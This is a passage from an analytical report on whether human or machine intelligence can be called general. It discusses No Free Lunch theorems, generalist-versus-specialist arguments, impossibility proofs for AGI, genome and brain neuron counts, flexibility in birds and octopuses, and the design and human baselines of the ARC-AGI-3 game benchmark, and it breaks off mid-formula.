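However, showing that real problems are not spread evenly over all the possibilities does not by itself tell us which method to use, a point Wolpert (2020) emphasizes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* A method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems that actually arise. If the labels always alternate, so that only "yes, no, yes" and "no, yes, no" can occur, then reversing B's label is always right and repeating it is always wrong.

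The remaining rule in the table, repeating A's label, is right for both the constant and the alternating functions, so it does as well as each specialist in that specialist's own field. It fails on the other four functions, but this doesn't matter if those never occur. The theorem therefore proves that any learner must do badly on some possible problems, but not that a generalist must do worse than a specialist on the problems that arise, which anyone arguing for specialists would have to show.

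Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which someone guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible guessing methods, and every method gets all three days right in exactly one history and all three wrong in exactly one other. They argue that treating all histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because past breakfasts would then carry no information about the next one. Wolpert agrees that this assumption is a tool for proofs and that the theorem is not a reason to believe it. Any method that works from data alone, and presumably any human learner, still needs an inductive bias, meaning built-in assumptions that favor some explanations of the data over others.

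Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that problems in very different fields are alike enough for one inductive bias to suit them all. They start from the fact that almost all possible data are random noise. Of all the possible lists of 1,000 yes-or-no labels, fewer than one in 500,000 could come from a program at least 20 bits shorter than the list itself. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over noise, which no system could learn from. Real data are very different, because they usually have descriptions much shorter than the data themselves.

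Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a learner designed for one field would suit others. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and whether people click on a link, and turned each row into a picture in which each pixel stood for one column. They then gave these pictures to convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs and treat neighboring pixels as related. The networks learned from the pictures even though the arrangement of the pixels meant nothing, and the researchers derived mathematical guarantees that accounted for most of the networks' accuracy on new data. They attribute the networks' success to a general preference for simple patterns, which they also found in language models, including untrained ones.

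If a design meant for photographs can handle airline delays, it is less surprising that a brain that evolved for foraging can handle orbital mechanics. But people collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so these tests don't measure how common such patterns are in problems nobody has thought to study. They also don't show that a learner with a broad bias performs as well as a tailored one in each field. They do undermine the view that the theorem requires a different learner for every field.

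### Flight, deep diving and what culture adds

The best evidence for human breadth is what people have done in places their ancestors never lived. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* that a peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface. Neither animal could survive the other's dive, but people have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in vehicles they designed. No evolved instinct prepared them to do this or to go to the moon.

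Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people adapt extremely well, but only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". If that range includes only what foragers did, such as tracking animals and making spears, the claim is false, because people can also design jet engines. If it includes planning, spatial reasoning and toolmaking in general, it covers jet engine design along with most of engineering and science. A few evolved abilities that extend that far are roughly what other people mean by general intelligence.

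Flight is also better evidence than the invention of chess, which Hassabis mentions. People made up the rules of chess, and a game that human minds couldn't follow would never have become popular, whereas nobody chose the laws of aerodynamics to suit us. Flight is still a somewhat selected example, because we hear much more about the natural problems people solved than about those nobody solved.

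It is less clear how much of this breadth belongs to individual people. No single person could design and build a 747 from nothing, and someone born 50,000 years ago with much the same brain would not have come close. Armstrong thinks that people in organizations, or with computers, are closer to general intelligences than individuals are. He adds that human societies took a long time to become as powerful as they are, and had to build on the past to do so.

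Culture can't be the whole explanation, because people need the ability to use it. An engineering student can learn in a few years what took generations to discover, and could have studied medicine or law instead. A mouse exposed to the same culture would learn none of it. Someone also had to make each discovery for the first time, usually with help, but not from anyone who already knew the answer.

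Still, learning something from a good textbook is much easier than discovering it, and textbook authors write for human minds. Armstrong similarly says that people solve many problems only when the problems come in formats that suit human learning. Kaj Sotala, replying to the essay, suggested that people learn a subject well if they can translate it into something their brains handle natively. For example, a graph turns a table of numbers into a shape, which people are good at seeing. On this view, people can handle a wide range of problems partly because they have found ways to turn unfamiliar problems into familiar ones. Some subjects may not allow such a translation, or nobody may have found it yet.

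Culture and tools therefore complicate any comparison between people and machines. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text produced by human culture, and it may also have a calculator or a search engine. How broad its abilities look depends on whether we compare it with one person working from memory, one person with a computer and a library, or an entire profession.

### Whether specialists always win

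Even if the human mind is general, it would be a poor model for AI if specialized machines always did better. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite energy must divide it among its tasks, so each task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. They also cite negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two compete for the same capacity. Their example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind designed and trained specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. They argue that the AI that does this should not be the same one that folds laundry.

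The argument about energy assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 100 tasks and each takes 10 units of effort to learn, but 8 of those units go to skills that all the tasks share, such as reading and arithmetic. A hundred specialists would need 1,000 units in total, while a single learner would need 8 units for the shared skills and 2 for each task, or 208. If the tasks had nothing in common, the single learner would also need 1,000 units. The paper accepts that learning one task can help with another when they share structure. The effort that generality requires therefore depends on how much the tasks share and how often they interfere with one another, which only experiments can show.

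The record so far is mixed. AlphaFold is a real success for specialization, but Goldblum and colleagues observe that a few neural network designs have replaced most of the separate methods engineers once used for images, language and other kinds of data. Goldfeder and his co-authors could accept this, because they distinguish knowing about a field from concentrating on it. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. The two positions are compatible, since one design can be trained separately for each job. Similarly, people's brains are much alike, and years of practice make one person a surgeon and another a pilot.

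Armstrong's version of the objection is more precise. Suppose an AI has social, spatial and scientific ability, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. Multiplying favors balance, because one very low score greatly reduces the product. Suppose also it takes equal effort to build a balanced AI with scores of (10, 10, 10), a less balanced one with (20, 20, 5) and a specialist with (100, 5, 5). Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist is still the most powerful.

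Specialists could be joined together, but Armstrong's model shows that the result depends greatly on how well they combine. If (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) combined perfectly, they would form (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. If they combined badly and formed only (21, 21, 5), the power would be 2,205, less than that of either specialist alone. Armstrong invented the numbers to show what a world hostile to generalists would be like, so the model proves nothing about real minds. He still believed that general intelligence was possible and deserved the most worry.

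Armstrong also argued from history that since 1956 AI had made great progress in narrow areas and very little in general ones. That was fair in 2014, but it is much less persuasive now that a single language model can do so many kinds of tasks, even if breadth is not the same as flexibility.

Wei Dai, another commenter, raised the best objection based on what humans have done. People have specialized in hundreds or thousands of fields, including chemical engineering and programming, before evolution produced any creature that specializes in them. This would be hard to explain if learning generally and specializing later were a poor way to get good at something. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning may be enough to achieve a lot, and that humans still score poorly on measures that don't take humans as their standard. But with this reply Armstrong gives up the claim that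 a generalist must be weak in practice, because humans, even if mediocre by some absolute standard, have still outdone anything else evolution had produced in those fields.

A generalist can also build specialists or call on them, as people do when they write a chess program or consult a doctor. Sotala suggested that the core of a general intelligence might be a module that has no great skill but produces specialized modules for whatever comes up. Armstrong doubted that the parts would work together so easily. He gave the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's, which requires deciding how much time to spend charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. An expert in only one of these tasks could not decide how to divide the time, because that requires some understanding of all three.

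Goldfeder and colleagues recommend combining specialists into larger systems where needed. They note that some AI models already send each query to a specialized part of the network, and they count this as a victory for specialization. That is true of the internal design, but if a system sent work on proteins to one part and laundry to another, anyone who used it or had to oppose it would still be dealing with a single system that could do both.

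### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and his co-authors propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. It need not have all these abilities at the outset. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

They say a good definition of the field's goal must be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and that the usual definitions of AGI each fail to meet at least one of these criteria. Legg and Hutter's covers too much to be feasible. Definitions based on human abilities are inconsistent because they call a limited range "general". OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, would require an ever-growing set of tests.

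SAI itself has some trouble with the last test. Measuring how fast a system learns new tasks requires choosing the tasks and the level of skill it must reach. The definition says that tasks outside the human range must have "utility", but the paper leaves that word undefined and treats the choice of definition as a separate debate. Speed is also ambiguous. Suppose two systems each learn a new game in an hour, but one plays a million practice games in that time and the other plays twenty. They are equally fast, but most people would call the second a better learner. Chollet's measure, which the paper calls the closest to its own, divides by experience, so it would rank the second higher.

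Even so, speed of adaptation is a better target than a fixed list of skills, because it would favor Beth and her map over Alice and her routes. It is also very demanding, because a system that could learn to beat people at anything they do, and at useful things they can't do, would need more flexibility than any human has. If it also learned quickly, it would soon meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in any field where someone set it to work. The paper opposes generality as a goal but sets a goal that only an extremely flexible system could reach. The likely reply is that several systems could share the work, since the paper rejects the idea of one architecture for everything. But something would still have to work out which skills a new problem calls for and how to acquire them.

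### Where the two sides really disagree

Much of the dispute is about the word "general". LeCun reserves it for the ability to do almost anything, which people obviously lack. Hassabis uses it for an ability to learn that would be unlimited given unlimited time and memory. Neither denies that people can learn an impressive variety of things or claims that Carlsen plays perfect chess. LeCun even considers learning new things central to intelligence. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he cites a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know". That is very close to what this report calls flexibility, and by that standard people have a lot of it.

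Apart from the dispute over words, there is a factual disagreement about how quickly human learning gets worse as problems become less like those our ancestors faced. If LeCun is right, people should do well when they can treat a problem as a matter of objects, space, tools or other people, and fail abruptly when they can't. If Hassabis is right, learning should gradually become slower and need more help from notation and machines, without failing abruptly. The history of engineering supports Hassabis over a very wide range of problems, though much of that success is due to culture, and LeCun's view also predicts that people can handle objects in space, such as submarines. Chess partly supports both views, since people who have never seen the game can soon play it tolerably, but the best players, after a lifetime of practice, are still far weaker than a program that runs on a phone.

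## Whether flexibility requires something as intricate as a human brain

Whether or not we call the human mind general, it is the most flexible one known, and the brain behind it is extraordinarily intricate. An adult brain has about 86 billion neurons, which signal to one another across something like 100 trillion junctions, or synapses. Many people infer that nothing much simpler, or much different, could be as flexible. They may mean any of three things:

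1. A copy of a human mind would need human-like intricacy, the evolved detail of our brains and bodies.
2. Any flexible mind would need human-like intricacy.
3. Any flexible mind would need intricacy of some kind, which might be quite unlike ours and which the system might acquire by learning.

The claim about copying is close to a truism. A program that reproduced a particular woman's memories, accent and fear of dogs would need something corresponding to whatever produces them in her brain. It doesn't follow that a machine needs any of this to learn a new branch of mathematics. If every flexible mind needed human-like intricacy, engineers could build a flexible machine only by reproducing much of the brain's organization. The requirement is far weaker if any kind of intricacy will do, because a trained neural network already contains billions of numbers that no programmer chose.

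People run these claims together partly because "human intelligence" covers so much. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, by Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, argues that the phrase is ill-defined and that people often confuse intelligence with broader aspects of being human. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, by Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), says that discussions of AI take human-like intelligence as the standard without acknowledging it. That standard makes more sense for someone who wants to copy a person than for someone who wants to know whether a machine could learn whatever a person can.

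### Whether the brain is too complex to model

The most sweeping argument for necessity comes from an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, claim that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, or even of a crow. In simplified form, they argue as follows:

- An AGI would have to be at least about as intelligent as a human being.
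- The only way to engineer such a thing is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
- Such models are impossible for complex systems, and the brain and nervous system form a complex system.
- An AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that complex systems obey the laws of physics, but they think nobody can use those laws to predict how such systems will behave. Turbulence, the irregular swirling of a fluid, is one of their simplest examples. They believe the limit lies in mathematics, so faster computers would not help, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

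William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, thinks the comparison fails because a perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, while no known law forbids AGI. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) contrasts the argument with the proof about the halting problem, the problem of telling, for any program, whether it will ever stop. No program can do this, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith claim an impossibility of that kind but derive no such contradiction. They survey existing mathematical methods, find them all inadequate, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having doubted that better ones would come. At most this shows that nobody currently knows how to build AGI.

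Even if no model will ever predict a brain, an AGI need not emulate one, as Rapaport points out. Emulating a brain means following the same internal procedure. It would be enough to simulate one, which means producing similar results by any method. Two programs can alphabetize the same list of names in completely different ways. The results needn't match any particular person's either, since people vary a great deal and a machine would only have to fall within the human range.

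Landgrebe and Smith also hold that approximate models are bound to fail because their errors grow exponentially. Weather models have this problem, so they can't predict which days next month will be stormy, but their simulated storms form, move and die out much as real storms do. An approximate copy of someone's brain would likewise soon think different thoughts from the original, just as identical twins think different thoughts from each other. Although the copy would be useless for predicting that person, it might still be a perfectly good mind.

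In practical matters, Landgrebe and Smith set a standard that people don't meet. They want self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers have nothing like it. People get by with incomplete models of the world, and he suspects they have to, because a mind that tried to take everything into account could never act.

So the argument, if it succeeded, would mainly block one route to machine intelligence, which is scanning a human brain and running the copy. It would rule out all flexible machines only if emulation were the only way to build one, and that is the point in dispute. Evolution produced brains without modeling anything, so a flexible mind can arise without a predictive model of one. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that evolution worked with living matter, whereas a computer can only run mathematical models. But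 then the question is whether a computer can learn models good enough to act on, and showing that brains can't be predicted doesn't answer it.

Their forecasts about language also look weaker now. *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes that their book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. They claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Rapaport remarks that ChatGPT arguably does respond appropriately, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it.

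### Whether learning to behave like a person is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that the mind is a kind of computation but deny that anyone could find the right program by training on data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free, unbiased examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She also knows that a suitable program exists and fits in her computer's memory.

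The standard she has to meet is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviors and B_s the set of behaviors that a person might show in situation s. Her program A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors are human-like, it is 1 percent. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 100 and d = 2, for example, the program would have to beat chance by only one part in 10,000. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

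Van Rooij and her colleagues nonetheless conclude that the task is intractable, meaning that the work grows explosively with the size of the situations. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take 40 trillion years on a computer that does a billion steps per second.

Their proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each labeled yes or no, and promises that either some short, efficient program always gives the right label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given an assumption that most computer scientists believe.

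Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the strings as though they were situations and the labels as though they were behaviors. She would test the program it produced on fresh examples, repeat the process many times and keep the best program. She could then tell whether a perfect program exists by checking whether the best one clearly beat chance. But that problem has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues infer that the fast learning method can't exist. They call the AI systems that engineers will produce in the next few decades "decoys", which may look human-like but will fail to capture human behavior even approximately.

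The strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance, however, have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the data record human behavior in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof they can be anything that a computer can generate efficiently, including the output of a cryptographic function designed to look like noise. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source of data, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. A method might fail on cryptographic noise and still learn from human behavior, which is highly structured. For instance, a record of people's chess moves has to follow the rules of chess.

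To show that the argument is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behavior in it with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so learning to label those photographs ought to be intractable too, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. The argument would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

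One way to try to repair the proof is to find a part of human behavior that really is unlearnable. People can carry out many algorithms, perhaps including ones that scramble their inputs as thoroughly as a cryptographic function does. But they usually need pencil and paper for this, and Guerzhoy notes that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If someone encodes messages with a secret key and the data omit the key, no learner can predict the messages, but that is hardly an interesting limit on AI. A sound proof would also have to define "human-like" mathematically and allow for learners whose inductive biases happen to suit human behavior. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning to behave like a person is intractable, not that it is tractable.

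Even a repaired proof would be about copying people, not about flexibility itself. Dr. Ingenia's program passes only if it does what people would do. A chess program that plays a brilliant move no human would consider fails the test on that move, and a machine that learned new sciences in an inhuman way could fail it nearly everywhere. The theorem also doesn't show that a suitable program must be intricate, because it assumes that one exists and allows it to be short and fast.

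### What has to be innate

A more modest argument for building more structure into machines is that every learner needs an inductive bias, and the human one is partly inborn. The psychologist Gary Marcus applied this to AI in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). AlphaZero was a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and its developers presented it as having started from a blank slate. Marcus replied that they had given it the rules, a method for searching possible moves and a network design suited to boards. He proposed ten things a more general learner might need from the start, including representations of objects, a sense of cause and effect, and the distinction between a kind of thing and an individual of that kind.

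Marcus's list supports the need for a good inductive bias, but it falls far short of describing a human brain. Many different designs could incorporate its ten broad principles, and a system might learn some of them. Language models start out with no explicit notion of an object or a cause, yet they learn to answer many questions about both. How well they can do this on problems that are new to them is an empirical question.

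The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a stronger case from animals in *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (2019). A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Neither has time to learn these skills, so evolution must have built most of what they need into their brains. Zador concludes that AI researchers who explain animal intelligence by clever learning rules have overlooked the wiring animals are born with.

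He also thinks that it is misleading to compare a network's training with a child's education. The network begins with random numbers, while the child begins with the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection. A better comparison for training would be evolution and childhood together. This explains much of the difference in how much data they need. A child may hear about 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much text. (The child also sees, touches and moves things, so words are only part of what the child learns from.)

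Innate structure therefore looks like a way to learn quickly from little data, but it is less clear that it is the only way. If evolution found useful structure by trial and error, training might find it too, using more data. Chollet's measure of intelligence discounts inborn knowledge, so people who learn quickly because evolution prepared them score lower than a system that learns equally fast without such help.

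### How much the genome can specify

DNA limits how much structure a human can inherit. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. (A person inherits two copies, but they are so similar that the second adds little.) If the genome had to list the brain's 100 trillion synapses, it would have one bit for about every 16,000 of them.

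A real list would need much more than one bit per synapse. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so naming the target of every synapse would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times the size of the human genome. Zador made a similar calculation and called the constraint a "genomic bottleneck". The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to hold such a list. The worm has 302 neurons and around 7,000 synapses, so listing their targets would take about 8 kilobytes, and its genome holds about 25 megabytes.

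Much of the human genome probably doesn't specify anything. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) estimated how much of it natural selection protects from change in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*. That share comes to about 64 megabytes, which must specify the liver and the immune system as well as the brain. So the genome must specify the brain mostly through general rules, such as which kinds of cell to make and which chemical signals their branches should follow, with the same rules applying to millions of neurons at once.

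This is a limit on what the DNA itself can specify. The calculation leaves out the cell that reads the DNA. Without a cell, the 775 megabytes could not produce a baby, just as a compressed film cannot play without the software that unpacks it. The calculation also leaves out development, which depends heavily on physics and chemistry. Before a mammal's eyes open, for example, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retinas and help organize their connections to the brain. After birth, experience strengthens some synapses and removes many others.

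A short specification can still be hard to find. A modern encryption key can be only 32 bytes long, yet no computer could find it by trying every possibility. The genome's small size is therefore poor evidence that engineers will soon find an equally good specification for a flexible mind.

It is good evidence, however, against the idea that someone would have to design all the brain's intricacy in advance. Evolution produced a comparatively short set of rules from which an intricate brain develops, partly by learning. Engineers who train neural networks do something broadly similar. A program that trains a small language model can fit into a few hundred lines of code. Training set all 175 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which take up about 350 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, more than 400 times the size of the human genome. This fits the claim that flexible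 minds need some kind of intricacy but can acquire it, though it doesn't prove that a language model's intricacy is the right kind.

### Whether a mind needs a body

Perhaps a brain cannot acquire the right structure without a body to learn through. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain among the fallacies of AI research. She drew on psychologists who hold that people understand even abstract ideas through perception, movement and emotion. On this view, we understand a warm friendship or a heavy responsibility partly through our bodily experience of warmth and weight. A system that has only processed text would learn how people use these words but lack the bodily experience that gives them their meaning.

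Some evidence suggests that no particular part of the body is essential. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight as an infant in the 1680s, became a professor of mathematics at Cambridge and lectured there on optics. Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016), in *Typical Action Perception and Interpretation without Motor Simulation*, tested people born with no arms or with severely shortened ones. They recognized and interpreted hand movements as well as people with typical arms did, although they had never been able to make those movements themselves. But all of these people had other senses and other ways to act, and brains that evolved to control a body. Nobody has observed a human mind that developed without any body at all.

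The best argument that a mind needs a body is that acting on the world teaches things that watching doesn't. A child who pushes a cup off a table learns that pushing makes it fall, which a child who only sees cups fall may not know. If this is why bodies matter, then a flexible mind needs some way to act and observe the results. A robot, a simulated world, or a computer on which a program can run experiments could provide that without a human body.

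By 2026 Mitchell saw AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that operates through non-human mechanisms, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She recommends studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, who can't explain what they are thinking either. This is a warning against assuming that a system works like a person because it answers like one. Non-human mechanisms could still be flexible, and the animals in her comparison are a reason to think they can be.

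### Primates, birds and octopuses

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain mostly doesn't stand out among primate brains, though it ought to if human flexibility depended on some unique organ or type of tissue. She developed a method of dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she described the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain its size. A typical primate brain weighing 1.5 kilograms would have about 93 billion neurons, close to the human count of 86 billion, while a rodent brain of that weight would have only 12 billion.

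Herculano-Houzel's finding suggests that much of the difference between people and other primates comes from having more of the same brain material. Chimpanzees make probes for catching termites and crack nuts with stones, but none has built a bow or learned to read a story. They have less than half as many neurons in the cerebral cortex as we do. However, neuron counts don't show whether the wiring is the same, and human brains also develop more slowly and have specialized areas for language. The finding therefore weakens the case for a uniquely human component but doesn't rule one out.

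The number of neurons can't be the whole explanation either. The table gives counts from Herculano-Houzel's group and from *Birds Have Primate-like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (Olkowicz and colleagues, 2016), which she also worked on. For birds, the last column covers the pallium, the part of the forebrain that roughly corresponds to the mammalian cortex.

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex or pallium |
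|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. The long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons as a human in the cortex itself, an estimated 37 billion (Mortensen et al., 2014, *Quantitative Relationships in Delphinid Neocortex*). Pilot whales live in close social groups and hunt squid at great depths, yet they have no technology. They also have no hands and can't light a fire under water, so it is hard to tell whether their minds or their bodies hold them back.

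Birds show that a flexible brain can be small and look very different from ours. A macaw's brain weighs a quarter as much as a macaque's, but its pallium has more neurons than the macaque's cortex. The pallium lacks the six layers of the mammalian cortex. In *Neuron Numbers Link Innovativeness with Both Absolute and Relative Brain Size in Birds*, Sol, Olkowicz and colleagues (2022) estimated neuron counts for 111 bird species and found that species with more neurons in the pallium were more likely to discover new foods and new ways of getting them.

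Some captive birds solve problems that their ancestors almost certainly never faced. In a 2013 study, Auersperg and colleagues gave Goffin's cockatoos, a kind of parrot, a box with five different locks, each of which blocked the next. One bird opened them all without help in less than two hours. When the researchers later removed some of the locks or changed their order, the birds adjusted what they did. *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) describes ravens that were taught to open a box with a stone. When offered a tray of objects while the box was gone, they usually chose the stone and kept it until the box returned, even 17 hours later. Wild ravens don't use tools like this. The biologist Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a simple model of learning from rewards could produce similar choices, so the ravens may not have been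 imagining the future.

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools in the wild, but *Of Babies and Birds* (Taylor and colleagues, 2014) found that they failed at a task two-year-old children could do. The crows saw that an object released food when it moved, but they didn't work out that they could move it themselves. No crow or parrot has come close to mastering a human language, and none passes on a growing body of technology. Matching a crow's flexibility would therefore be a modest achievement by human standards, but Landgrebe and Smith think machines can never do it.

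The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago, and three papers in *Science* in February 2025 examined how much of their brain circuitry has evolved separately since. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Convergence of Sensory Circuits in the Pallium of Amniotes*, compared developing chicks, mice and geckos. Circuits that process sensory information in similar ways formed in different places, at different times and from different precursor cells, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved them independently. Zaremba and colleagues found that the neurons that inhibit others had stayed similar in chickens and mammals, while many of those that excite others had diverged. Hecker and colleagues compared the DNA switches that control each type of cell and found that some excitatory neurons in the two groups are still very similar. So the two designs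 are only partly independent, but they differ enough to show that the kind of problem solving seen in crows and monkeys doesn't require a layered cortex.

The octopus is even more distantly related to us. Our last common ancestor lived more than 550 million years ago and was probably a simple wormlike animal. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, which can carry out many movements with little direction from the central brain. Octopuses can learn to open jars. *Defensive Tool Use in a Coconut-Carrying Octopus* (Finn, Tregenza and Norman, 2009) describes octopuses that carried halves of coconut shells across the sea floor and later hid inside them.

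But experiments in the 1960s suggested that octopuses can't learn to tell objects apart by weight, apparently because the central brain gets too little information about what the arms are doing. Most octopus species live only a year or two and aren't taught by their parents, so each animal has to discover nearly everything for itself. We can't tell how much more an octopus might learn in a longer, more social life. Octopuses are good evidence that a nervous system organized very differently from ours can produce some flexibility, but not that it can produce as much as humans have.

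### What evolution's example can show

The animal evidence counts against the claim that all flexibility requires human-like intricacy. It can't refute the claim that human breadth requires it, because no animal has human breadth. That breadth may depend on something only humans have, such as the brain areas we use for language, but humans are the only known case, and we can't tell from one case which features were necessary. Humans have language and a large cortex, but they also have ten fingers and a long childhood, and we can't tell from the human case alone which of these a machine could do without.

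More cases would help only up to a point, because evolution can't produce every design. It can only modify existing animals, which are made of living cells, and each generation must survive long enough to reproduce. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved powered flight separately, all by flapping their wings. Airplanes need lift just as birds do, but they have fixed wings and a separate source of thrust, so flapping isn't necessary for flight even though it evolved four times. Likewise, the human brain proves that one design is sufficient for human flexibility, but finding out which parts of it are necessary requires either a theory of how flexibility works or machines that are as flexible without them.

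## How flexible today's AI systems are on tasks new to them

Language models have none of the brain's evolved wiring, so if they can learn unfamiliar tasks as readily as people do, that wiring isn't necessary for such learning. But it is hard to find tasks that are new to them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, tried to create some by inventing 135 small video games for a test called ARC-AGI-3. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 percent. By November, several systems had scored above 97 percent.

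### Games without instructions

The foundation's two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 (Chollet's original ARC) and ARC-AGI-2, consisted of static puzzles. Each showed a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver had to find the rule that turned one grid of a pair into the other. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, after which the test puzzles are no longer very new to it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the games, gives evidence that something like this happened, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as plain numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. The foundation uses those colors for those numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them.

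In ARC-AGI-3 the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules by trying things, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Like the earlier puzzles, they assume only very basic knowledge.

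The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They asked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, which would mean that the games shared much of their logic. To rule out luck, they required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, with allowances for the introductory levels. They published 25 games as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of the private games.

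The foundation paid members of the public $115 to $140 to try the games in 90-minute sessions at a center in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people attempted each game, once each and without instructions. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten completed every level. So its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

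The designers reworked or dropped any game that too few people could solve, so the test covers only problems that suit human minds. It can show whether a machine has caught up with people on such problems, but not much about problems that might be easier for machines than for people.

### From actions to a score

For each level, the foundation ranked the people who finished it by how many actions they took, and used the middle person's count as the human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the AI takes a actions, the AI's score for the level is

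S = min(1.15, h/a)².

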